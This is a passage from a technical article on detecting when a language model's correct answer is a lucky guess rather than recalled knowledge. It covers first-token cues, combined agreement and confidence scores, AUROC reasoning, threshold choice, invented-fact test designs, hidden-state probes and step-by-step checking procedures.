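The smallest cue is the first token of the right answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models this token, which corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers of at least two tokens. But the cue can give the answer away, since a model given "P" as the start of the host of the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris.

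To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues also supplied wrong first tokens that led to the same type of answer and were about as probable under the model as the right one. They used questions for which the right first token was not among the model's top candidates.

| Model | Answer changed after right start | Answer changed after wrong start | More confident after right start |
|---|---|---|---|
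| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed either cue, so a changed answer is weak evidence of whether they knew the fact. The last column is better evidence, because a model with no relevant knowledge should be more confident after the right start only about half the time. If the models always preferred the right start when they knew the fact and otherwise chose either start equally often, they knew the fact in about 20% to 33% of these cases. A single comparison is still weak evidence about any one answer, since a model that is guessing passes it half the time.

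### When fragile recall counts as not knowing

Whether fragile recall counts as knowledge depends on whether the cue that aids it will be present when people use the model. Suppose a model gives the right date three times out of ten when it answers directly and nine times out of ten when it reasons first. A user who gets the right date from a service that answers directly has been lucky. If the service always has the model reason first, the model can reasonably count as knowing the date.

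A cue can't make a model reliable on open questions if only someone who already knows the answer can supply it. Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters with Llama-3.1-8B and chose among the resulting answers by the model's confidence. This helped only a little, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. If a model can pick the right date from a list but seldom produces it without one, a checker should keep flagging the answer on open questions but could stop flagging it on multiple-choice ones. The same applies to facts that a model recovers only under a few rewordings of the question.

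Calderon and colleagues require success in both directions, which is too strict for checking a single answer. Someone who asks where Oasis first played needs the model to be reliable only in that direction. Requiring both makes sense when the model must use the fact in many different ways.

Whether knowledge is fragile or missing also matters to a developer deciding how to improve a model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can turn rare correct answers into reliable recall by rewarding the model when it produces them. But rewarding a lucky guess would also make it more frequent, so improvement on the training questions alone would not show that the model already knew the answers.

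## Combining the signals, setting a threshold and testing the flag

Every signal passes some lucky guesses and flags some known answers. Combining two signals can help if they make different mistakes, but the checker still has to choose a threshold and measure how often the resulting flag is right.

### Agreement and stated confidence together

Del and colleagues tested a simple combination on three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B). Their 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences, and a "humanities" group that included law, business and psychology. The models answered each question ten times and stated their confidence each time.

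The researchers then repeatedly drew two, five or eight of the ten responses at random. For each draw, they found the most common answer and computed its agreement (the share of drawn responses that gave it) and the average confidence of those responses. The combined score is the average of these two numbers. If four of five responses say B, with an average confidence of 90%, agreement is 80% and the combined score is 85%. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

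| Tasks | Samples | Agreement | Stated confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.706 | 0.734 | 0.842 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.868 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 2 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0.802 |
| Other sciences | 5 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| Other sciences | 8 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 2 | 0.633 | 0.704 | 0.749 |
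| Humanities | 5 | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.764 |
| Humanities | 8 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score from two samples beat either signal alone from eight. The lead in mathematics comes mostly from a set of 60 competition problems, which counts for a third of that average. On the two larger math tests, with more than 1,300 questions each, the combined score from two samples beat stated confidence from eight by less than 0.01. Even a tie would be useful, because the combined score needs only a quarter of the samples.

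The humanities results are weaker, and law is the weakest subject. There the combined score reached only 0.654 with two samples and 0.681 with eight.

Combining the signals probably helps because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many right and wrong answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. This would explain why the exact weighting hardly mattered, as long as both signals had some weight. It also fits the finding that, as the number of samples grew, the two signals ranked answers more similarly and combining them helped less.

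These scores describe the most common answer. To tell whether the original answer was a lucky guess, the checker should instead use the share of new samples that match it and the average confidence the model states for it. Averaging won't detect a guess that the model repeats consistently, because a model that guesses "Copenhagen" every time with 95% confidence scores high on both signals.

### What right-against-wrong AUROC implies about luck

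Published AUROC figures can say something about luck if one is willing to make an assumption about how guesses score. Let L be the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses, and let A be the chance that a known answer scores higher than a guessed one. Now pick one correct and one wrong answer at random. With probability 1 − L the correct answer is a known one, and it scores higher with probability A. With probability L it is a lucky guess. If every wrong answer is also a guess, and lucky and wrong guesses score alike, the lucky one scores higher half the time. So

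measured AUROC = (1 − L) × A + L × 0.5.

For the test-taker who scores 70% on four-option questions, L is 1/7. If A is 0.90, the measured AUROC is 0.84. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of A from a published figure:

A = (measured AUROC − L/2) / (1 − L).

For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, Althoubi's measured AUROC of 0.605 and estimated lucky share of 53% give an A of 0.72. If the assumption holds, agreement was a much better guide to luck on that test than the published figure suggests.

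The formula can also be badly wrong. In the Danish painters example, the measured AUROC was 0.80 and 35 of the 135 correct answers were lucky, so the formula gives an A of 0.91. The true AUROC for separating known from lucky answers was 0.5. The assumption fails because many wrong answers were scattered guesses, which scored far below the steady lucky ones.

Misconceptions cause the opposite error. Suppose A is 0.90 and L is 1/7, but a third of the wrong answers are misconceptions that score just like known answers. The measured AUROC falls to 0.71, so the formula gives an A of only 0.74.

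On the graded view, there is no sharp line between known and guessed answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose chances of a correct answer were spread evenly between zero and one. A score equal to that chance, which ignored the answer given, had an AUROC of 0.83 for separating right answers from wrong ones. They present this as a warning, because such a score can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The same score would be ideal for someone who already knows that an answer is right and wants to know how lucky it was. A signal with an AUROC in the low 0.80s may therefore rank right answers perfectly by how lucky they were, or it may not detect lucky answers at all.

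*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) calls correctness a noisy proxy for a model's certainty. The paper adds up the confidence that Qwen3-8B assigns to competing answers to the same trivia question. The total tended to be higher when the model answered wrongly, but it also exceeded the proper maximum of 100% for a substantial share of correct answers. The paper attributes this to educated guesses, which are often correct, so some of those high totals may have correctly flagged a lucky guess.

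### Choosing a threshold

A flag marks every answer that scores below some threshold. Suppose a model gives 700 correct answers, of which it knew 600 and guessed 100. At one threshold, the flag marks 80% of the lucky guesses but also 10% of the known answers. That makes 80 + 60 = 140 marked answers, of which 57% are lucky guesses. Among the 560 answers that pass, 20 are lucky guesses, or 3.6%.

The 57% depends on both the flag and how common lucky guesses are. The table applies the same catch rate and false-alarm rate to sets of 700 correct answers with different shares of lucky guesses.

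| Lucky share of correct answers | Answers flagged | Lucky share of flagged answers | Lucky share of passed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 95 | 30% | 1% |
| 14% | 140 | 57% | 4% |
| 50% | 315 | 89% | 18% |

Even with a good flag, then, most flagged answers on an easy test may be ones the model knew, and a worrying number of lucky guesses on a very hard test will go unflagged.

In practice the checker usually doesn't know which answers are right. If the 700 correct answers came from 1,000 questions with four options, there were also about 300 wrong guesses. A flag that catches wrong and lucky guesses at the same rate would catch 240 of the wrong ones. It would flag 380 answers in total, of which 240 are wrong, 80 are lucky and 60 are known. Accuracy among the 620 answers that pass would be 90%, up from 70% among all 1,000.

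A stricter threshold catches more lucky guesses but also flags more answers the model knows. Suppose it catches 95 of the 100 lucky guesses and flags 180 of the 600 known answers. Compared with the first threshold, it catches 15 more lucky guesses but adds 120 needless checks, or eight for each extra lucky guess caught. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed lucky guess would do, compared with the effort of eight needless checks.

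Thresholds don't carry over well from one set of questions to another. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports testing an entropy signal on 100 questions that a model could answer and 100 that it could not. It advises users to reset the threshold on questions from their own field, since the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions will differ. It also warns that a confident "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confidently stated fact, so users should set refusals aside before counting what the flag caught. Thresholds also depend on the number of samples, so one chosen for scores from eight samples won't suit the coarser scores from two.

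Small tests give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a flag catches 80 of 100 lucky guesses, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. If it catches 16 of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The checker should choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the catch rate on another, because a threshold usually looks better on the questions used to choose it.

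### Questions on which a correct answer must be luck

Measuring a catch rate requires correct answers known to be lucky. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, produced some by hiding information. Each prompt showed a table of five candidates, a rule for choosing the one that qualified, and one relevant field marked as not supplied. Each prompt had two hidden completions, and the missing value made a named candidate correct in one and wrong in the other. Because the prompt was identical for both, a model that named a candidate without looking up the field could be right only by luck.

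In one experiment, Qwen3-32B was given 64 cases in which it could look up a missing field with a single tool call and was instructed not to guess. It still gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right and 10 wrong. Grading against an answer key would have counted 54 answers as correct, but the model had evidence for only 43 of them.

A simple program found all 21 unsupported answers without using the answer key. It tried every permitted value in the missing field and flagged the model's answer if the correct answer changed with the value. When the model then received the missing value, it corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 lucky ones, which the value now supported.

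A larger experiment ran each of 256 new prompts twice. Qwen gave 33 unsupported answers, spread over 31 prompts. For 29 of those prompts, it gave an unsupported answer in only one of the two runs, so asking again would usually have shown different behavior. Gemma 4 31B looked up the field in all 512 runs, so there were no lucky guesses to study.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also judges answers by what information was available, rather than by correctness alone. One of its question types asks for a value that is missing from a supplied document. Both designs test how models handle missing evidence in a prompt, but testing a flag on recalled facts requires controlling what the model learned in training.

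No model can know invented facts, but the answer options in a multiple-choice test can give them away. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write textbooks about it and then 488 four-option exam questions. Two physicians who had not read the textbooks each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The language models hadn't read the textbooks either, but averaged 64%.

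The classical correction for guessing would credit those models with knowing the answers to 52% of the questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Their correct answers apparently came from cues in the questions and options. *From Small to Large* (2026) suggests that options also help models on real medical exams. Twelve current models did much worse on the same questions without the options, and the average gap between smaller and larger models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points.

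Assigning the correct answers at random removes cues that could help a model guess. A tester can write a question about an invented person with four towns as options, then draw the birthplace at random. The question contains no clue to the right town, so every method of guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on average.

The invented names need to be checked. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that generates names from the letter patterns of real ones. The researchers used databases and web searches to remove names that matched real places or English words, but they could not guarantee that every remaining name was absent from the models' training data. This matters less when the facts are drawn at random, because an old text about a real person with the same name would not contain the new birthplace.

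### Teaching half of the facts

A test also needs facts that the model certainly knows. A good way to get them is to train a copy of the model on some of the invented facts and leave out the rest. This is better than using famous real facts, because a flag could separate those from invented ones based only on how familiar the names are.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence. The researchers varied the wording and kept some sentence patterns for testing, so a model could not do well by memorizing exact sentences. They also calculated how well an ideal model would do if it knew how common each birthplace was but nothing about any individual. A model has to learn about particular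 people to beat this baseline, and cannot do so by always guessing "Copenhagen".

*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses a similar method for single facts, such as that an invented drug cures an invented disease. Training includes several paraphrases of each fact but no questions. Afterwards, the model has to recall the drug, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

The two studies' methods can be combined to test a flag for lucky guesses, although neither study was designed to do this. Suppose the checker invents 1,000 people, teaches a model the birthplaces of 600, and then asks a four-option question about each person's birthplace. If the model learns everything it was taught, it will get 600 answers right from knowledge and about 100 by luck, the same numbers as in the threshold example. The number of lucky answers will usually fall between 83 and 117.

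The model may not learn every fact, so the checker must confirm which of the 600 facts the model knows, without using the signal under test. If "known" means that ten samples agree, the agreement rate is bound to perform well. Testing whether the model accepts the right birthplace and rejects a wrong one would be more independent.

Teaching also changes the model. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people quickly damaged what a model had already learned about others. Their models also became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began learning facts about individuals. A retrained copy may therefore guess more confidently than the original, and facts from a short burst of training may be easier or harder to recall than facts from years of web text. The catch rate from such a test is thus only an estimate of the original model's.

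### Confidence, difficulty and wording

Another approach is to check whether a signal still varies sensibly among correct answers alone. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* with 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. They used eight models and defined a problem's difficulty for each model as the share of the other seven that got it wrong.

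The table gives rank correlations between each signal and difficulty on problems the model answered correctly. A value of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution length | 0.481 | 0.588 | 0.535 |
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.423 | 0.550 | 0.486 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.398 | 0.476 | 0.437 |
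| Average token entropy | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.142 |

This tests for luck more directly than an ordinary AUROC does, because grading against an answer key would give all of these answers the same score. Token entropy averaged over a whole solution was the weakest signal by far. The order of the other three is less certain, since the researchers did not compute every signal for every model.

A problem's difficulty for other models is an imperfect sign that a correct answer was lucky. A model may have learned to solve a problem that other models get wrong, and its solution may be long because the problem takes many steps. Measuring length takes almost no extra computation, but a checker shouldn't flag an answer for its length alone.

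Qwen3-8B correctly chose E on a problem about a complex number, but the answer looks lucky. Three-quarters of the models in the comparison got the problem wrong. Across seven altered versions, Qwen3-8B chose E twice and A three times, and the software could not extract an answer from the other two. Only 4 of the 21 possible pairs of answers matched. The two missing answers may reflect formatting trouble, since one of those versions was a dialogue and the other a Chinese translation.

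Bao and colleagues also used consistency across rewordings to decide which problems to send to a stronger model, sending only those with middling consistency. This raised Phi-4's accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 72.1% when the problems were chosen at random. The other three gains were below one percentage point. In a related analysis, GPT-5.4 solved only a third of the hardest problems, and the weaker models already solved the easiest ones. A very inconsistent answer may therefore call for a reliable source instead of a stronger model.

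Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of scoring confidence on 11 models, using four sets of open questions. A good score should stay the same when only the instructions or the wording of the answer change, and it should change when the answer's meaning changes. Most methods met the first requirement but did badly when the meaning changed. The table shows results for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much more the scores differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

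| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| The same probability, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Probe reading the end of the answer | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| P(IK) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so it could not change with the answer. Low sensitivity is harder to interpret in the other methods because it partly reflects how widely a method spreads its scores. Rescaling the answer's probability cut its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04 but left its AUROC unchanged. Stated confidence has a more serious problem because its sensitivity and AUROC are both low.

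The good results for wording are also limited to small changes. Xia and colleagues varied instructions such as "answer the question" but kept the question fixed. When Zhao and colleagues made larger changes, such as shuffling the answer options, many flags changed.

### Whether a model's own states add anything

Hidden states would be especially valuable if they contained information about a model's knowledge that no outside observer could get. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether they do in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own hidden state at the end of the question, and others read the hidden state of a different model given the same question.

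On the full test sets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would fail usually applied to the other.

The next comparison used only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now did better than the best outside probe, closing about 5% of the gap between that probe and a perfect score, but they still had no advantage on mathematics. This fits the idea that factual recall depends on what each model happened to learn, while any capable model can detect how difficult a math problem is.

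Because the advantage is small, a checker who can't see inside a commercial model can give an open model the same questions and train a probe on the open model's hidden states, using the commercial model's marked answers as labels. The cross-model probe of Tan and colleagues relies on a similar idea. But these probes read only the question, so they can't show whether the model gave its usual answer.

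### A procedure for text only

A checker who sees only the model's replies can start with three short requests and add more when the result is unclear.

1. Ask for the original answer's confidence in a fresh conversation. Then ask the question twice more, again in fresh conversations, and request a short answer and a confidence figure each time.
2. Average the share of new answers that match the original with the average confidence stated for the original answer. If the original is "1887" at 80% and the new answers are "1887" at 90% and "1889" at 70%, agreement is 50%, confidence is 85% and the score is 67.5%.
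3. If the score is near the threshold, ask eight more times with different wordings or option orders and recompute it. Use a threshold set for ten samples.
4. Ask the same question about a few similar subjects, including an invented one. If the same answer keeps coming back, flag it whatever its score.
5. Look up every flagged answer in a reliable source.

For multiple-choice questions, *Second Guess* (2026) offers a first check that takes only one extra request. It asks the question again with "I don't know" added as an option at a random position, and flags the original answer if the model's choice changes in any way. The experiments used four small models and 100 questions from each of four datasets, so the method needs retesting before use on a larger model.

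A reasoning model's compute use depends largely on how many full responses it generates. The results of Del and colleagues support starting with two responses and their confidence figures for every answer, then drawing more samples for the doubtful ones.

### With token probabilities

Token probabilities allow a checker to screen answers before paying for more samples.

1. Read the probability of the token that decides the answer. This costs nothing extra, and a low value is enough to flag a short answer with only one possible wording.
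2. Replace the subject with an invented one and read the probability of the same answer. If "Copenhagen" has a probability of 0.90 for the real painter and 0.35 for an invented one, the model has probably learned something about the real one. If both are near 0.90, the answer is probably a steady guess.
3. Compute P(True) for the answer and for one or two plausible alternatives. If the model endorses several answers that can't all be right, flag the original.
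4. Resample the whole response if the model reasoned before answering or if post-training has pushed nearly all its probabilities close to one.

The comparison in step 2 needs only one extra request, but the checker should measure how often the comparison catches invented facts before relying on it. An invented name may look foreign or unusual, and that alone can change the probability.

### With the full weights

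A checker with the model's full weights can run many samples at once, read the hidden states and train a copy of the model for testing.

1. Teach a copy some invented facts, leave out others, and use the two groups to set thresholds for the signals above.
2. Train a probe on the hidden states at the end of each answer, with known and guessed answers as its two classes. Test it on types of question that it did not see in training.
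3. Compare the probe with agreement, P(True) and a probe on another model's hidden states. Keep it only if it catches more lucky guesses at the same false-alarm rate.
4. For answers that matter most, test whether they depend on what the model learned about the subject.

A probe can do well where resampling fails. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples. These figures measure how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, rather than lucky guesses from knowledge. Probes can also give wrong answers high scores. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the average probe score was 0.71 on training questions that a model got wrong in all 20 tries, with the options shuffled. Random guessing among four options would almost always have been right at least once, so the model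 was probably making the same errors consistently. A lucky guess that the model repeats consistently might get a similarly high score.

Cheang and colleagues applied a test like the one in step 4 to wrong answers, intervening in the models' computations to estimate how much each answer relied on learned associations with its subject. A checker could do the same with correct answers. If the model still answers "Copenhagen" after the intervention removes the information about the painter, it was probably relying on something more general. If the answer changes, it depended on the painter, though perhaps only on a Danish-sounding name.
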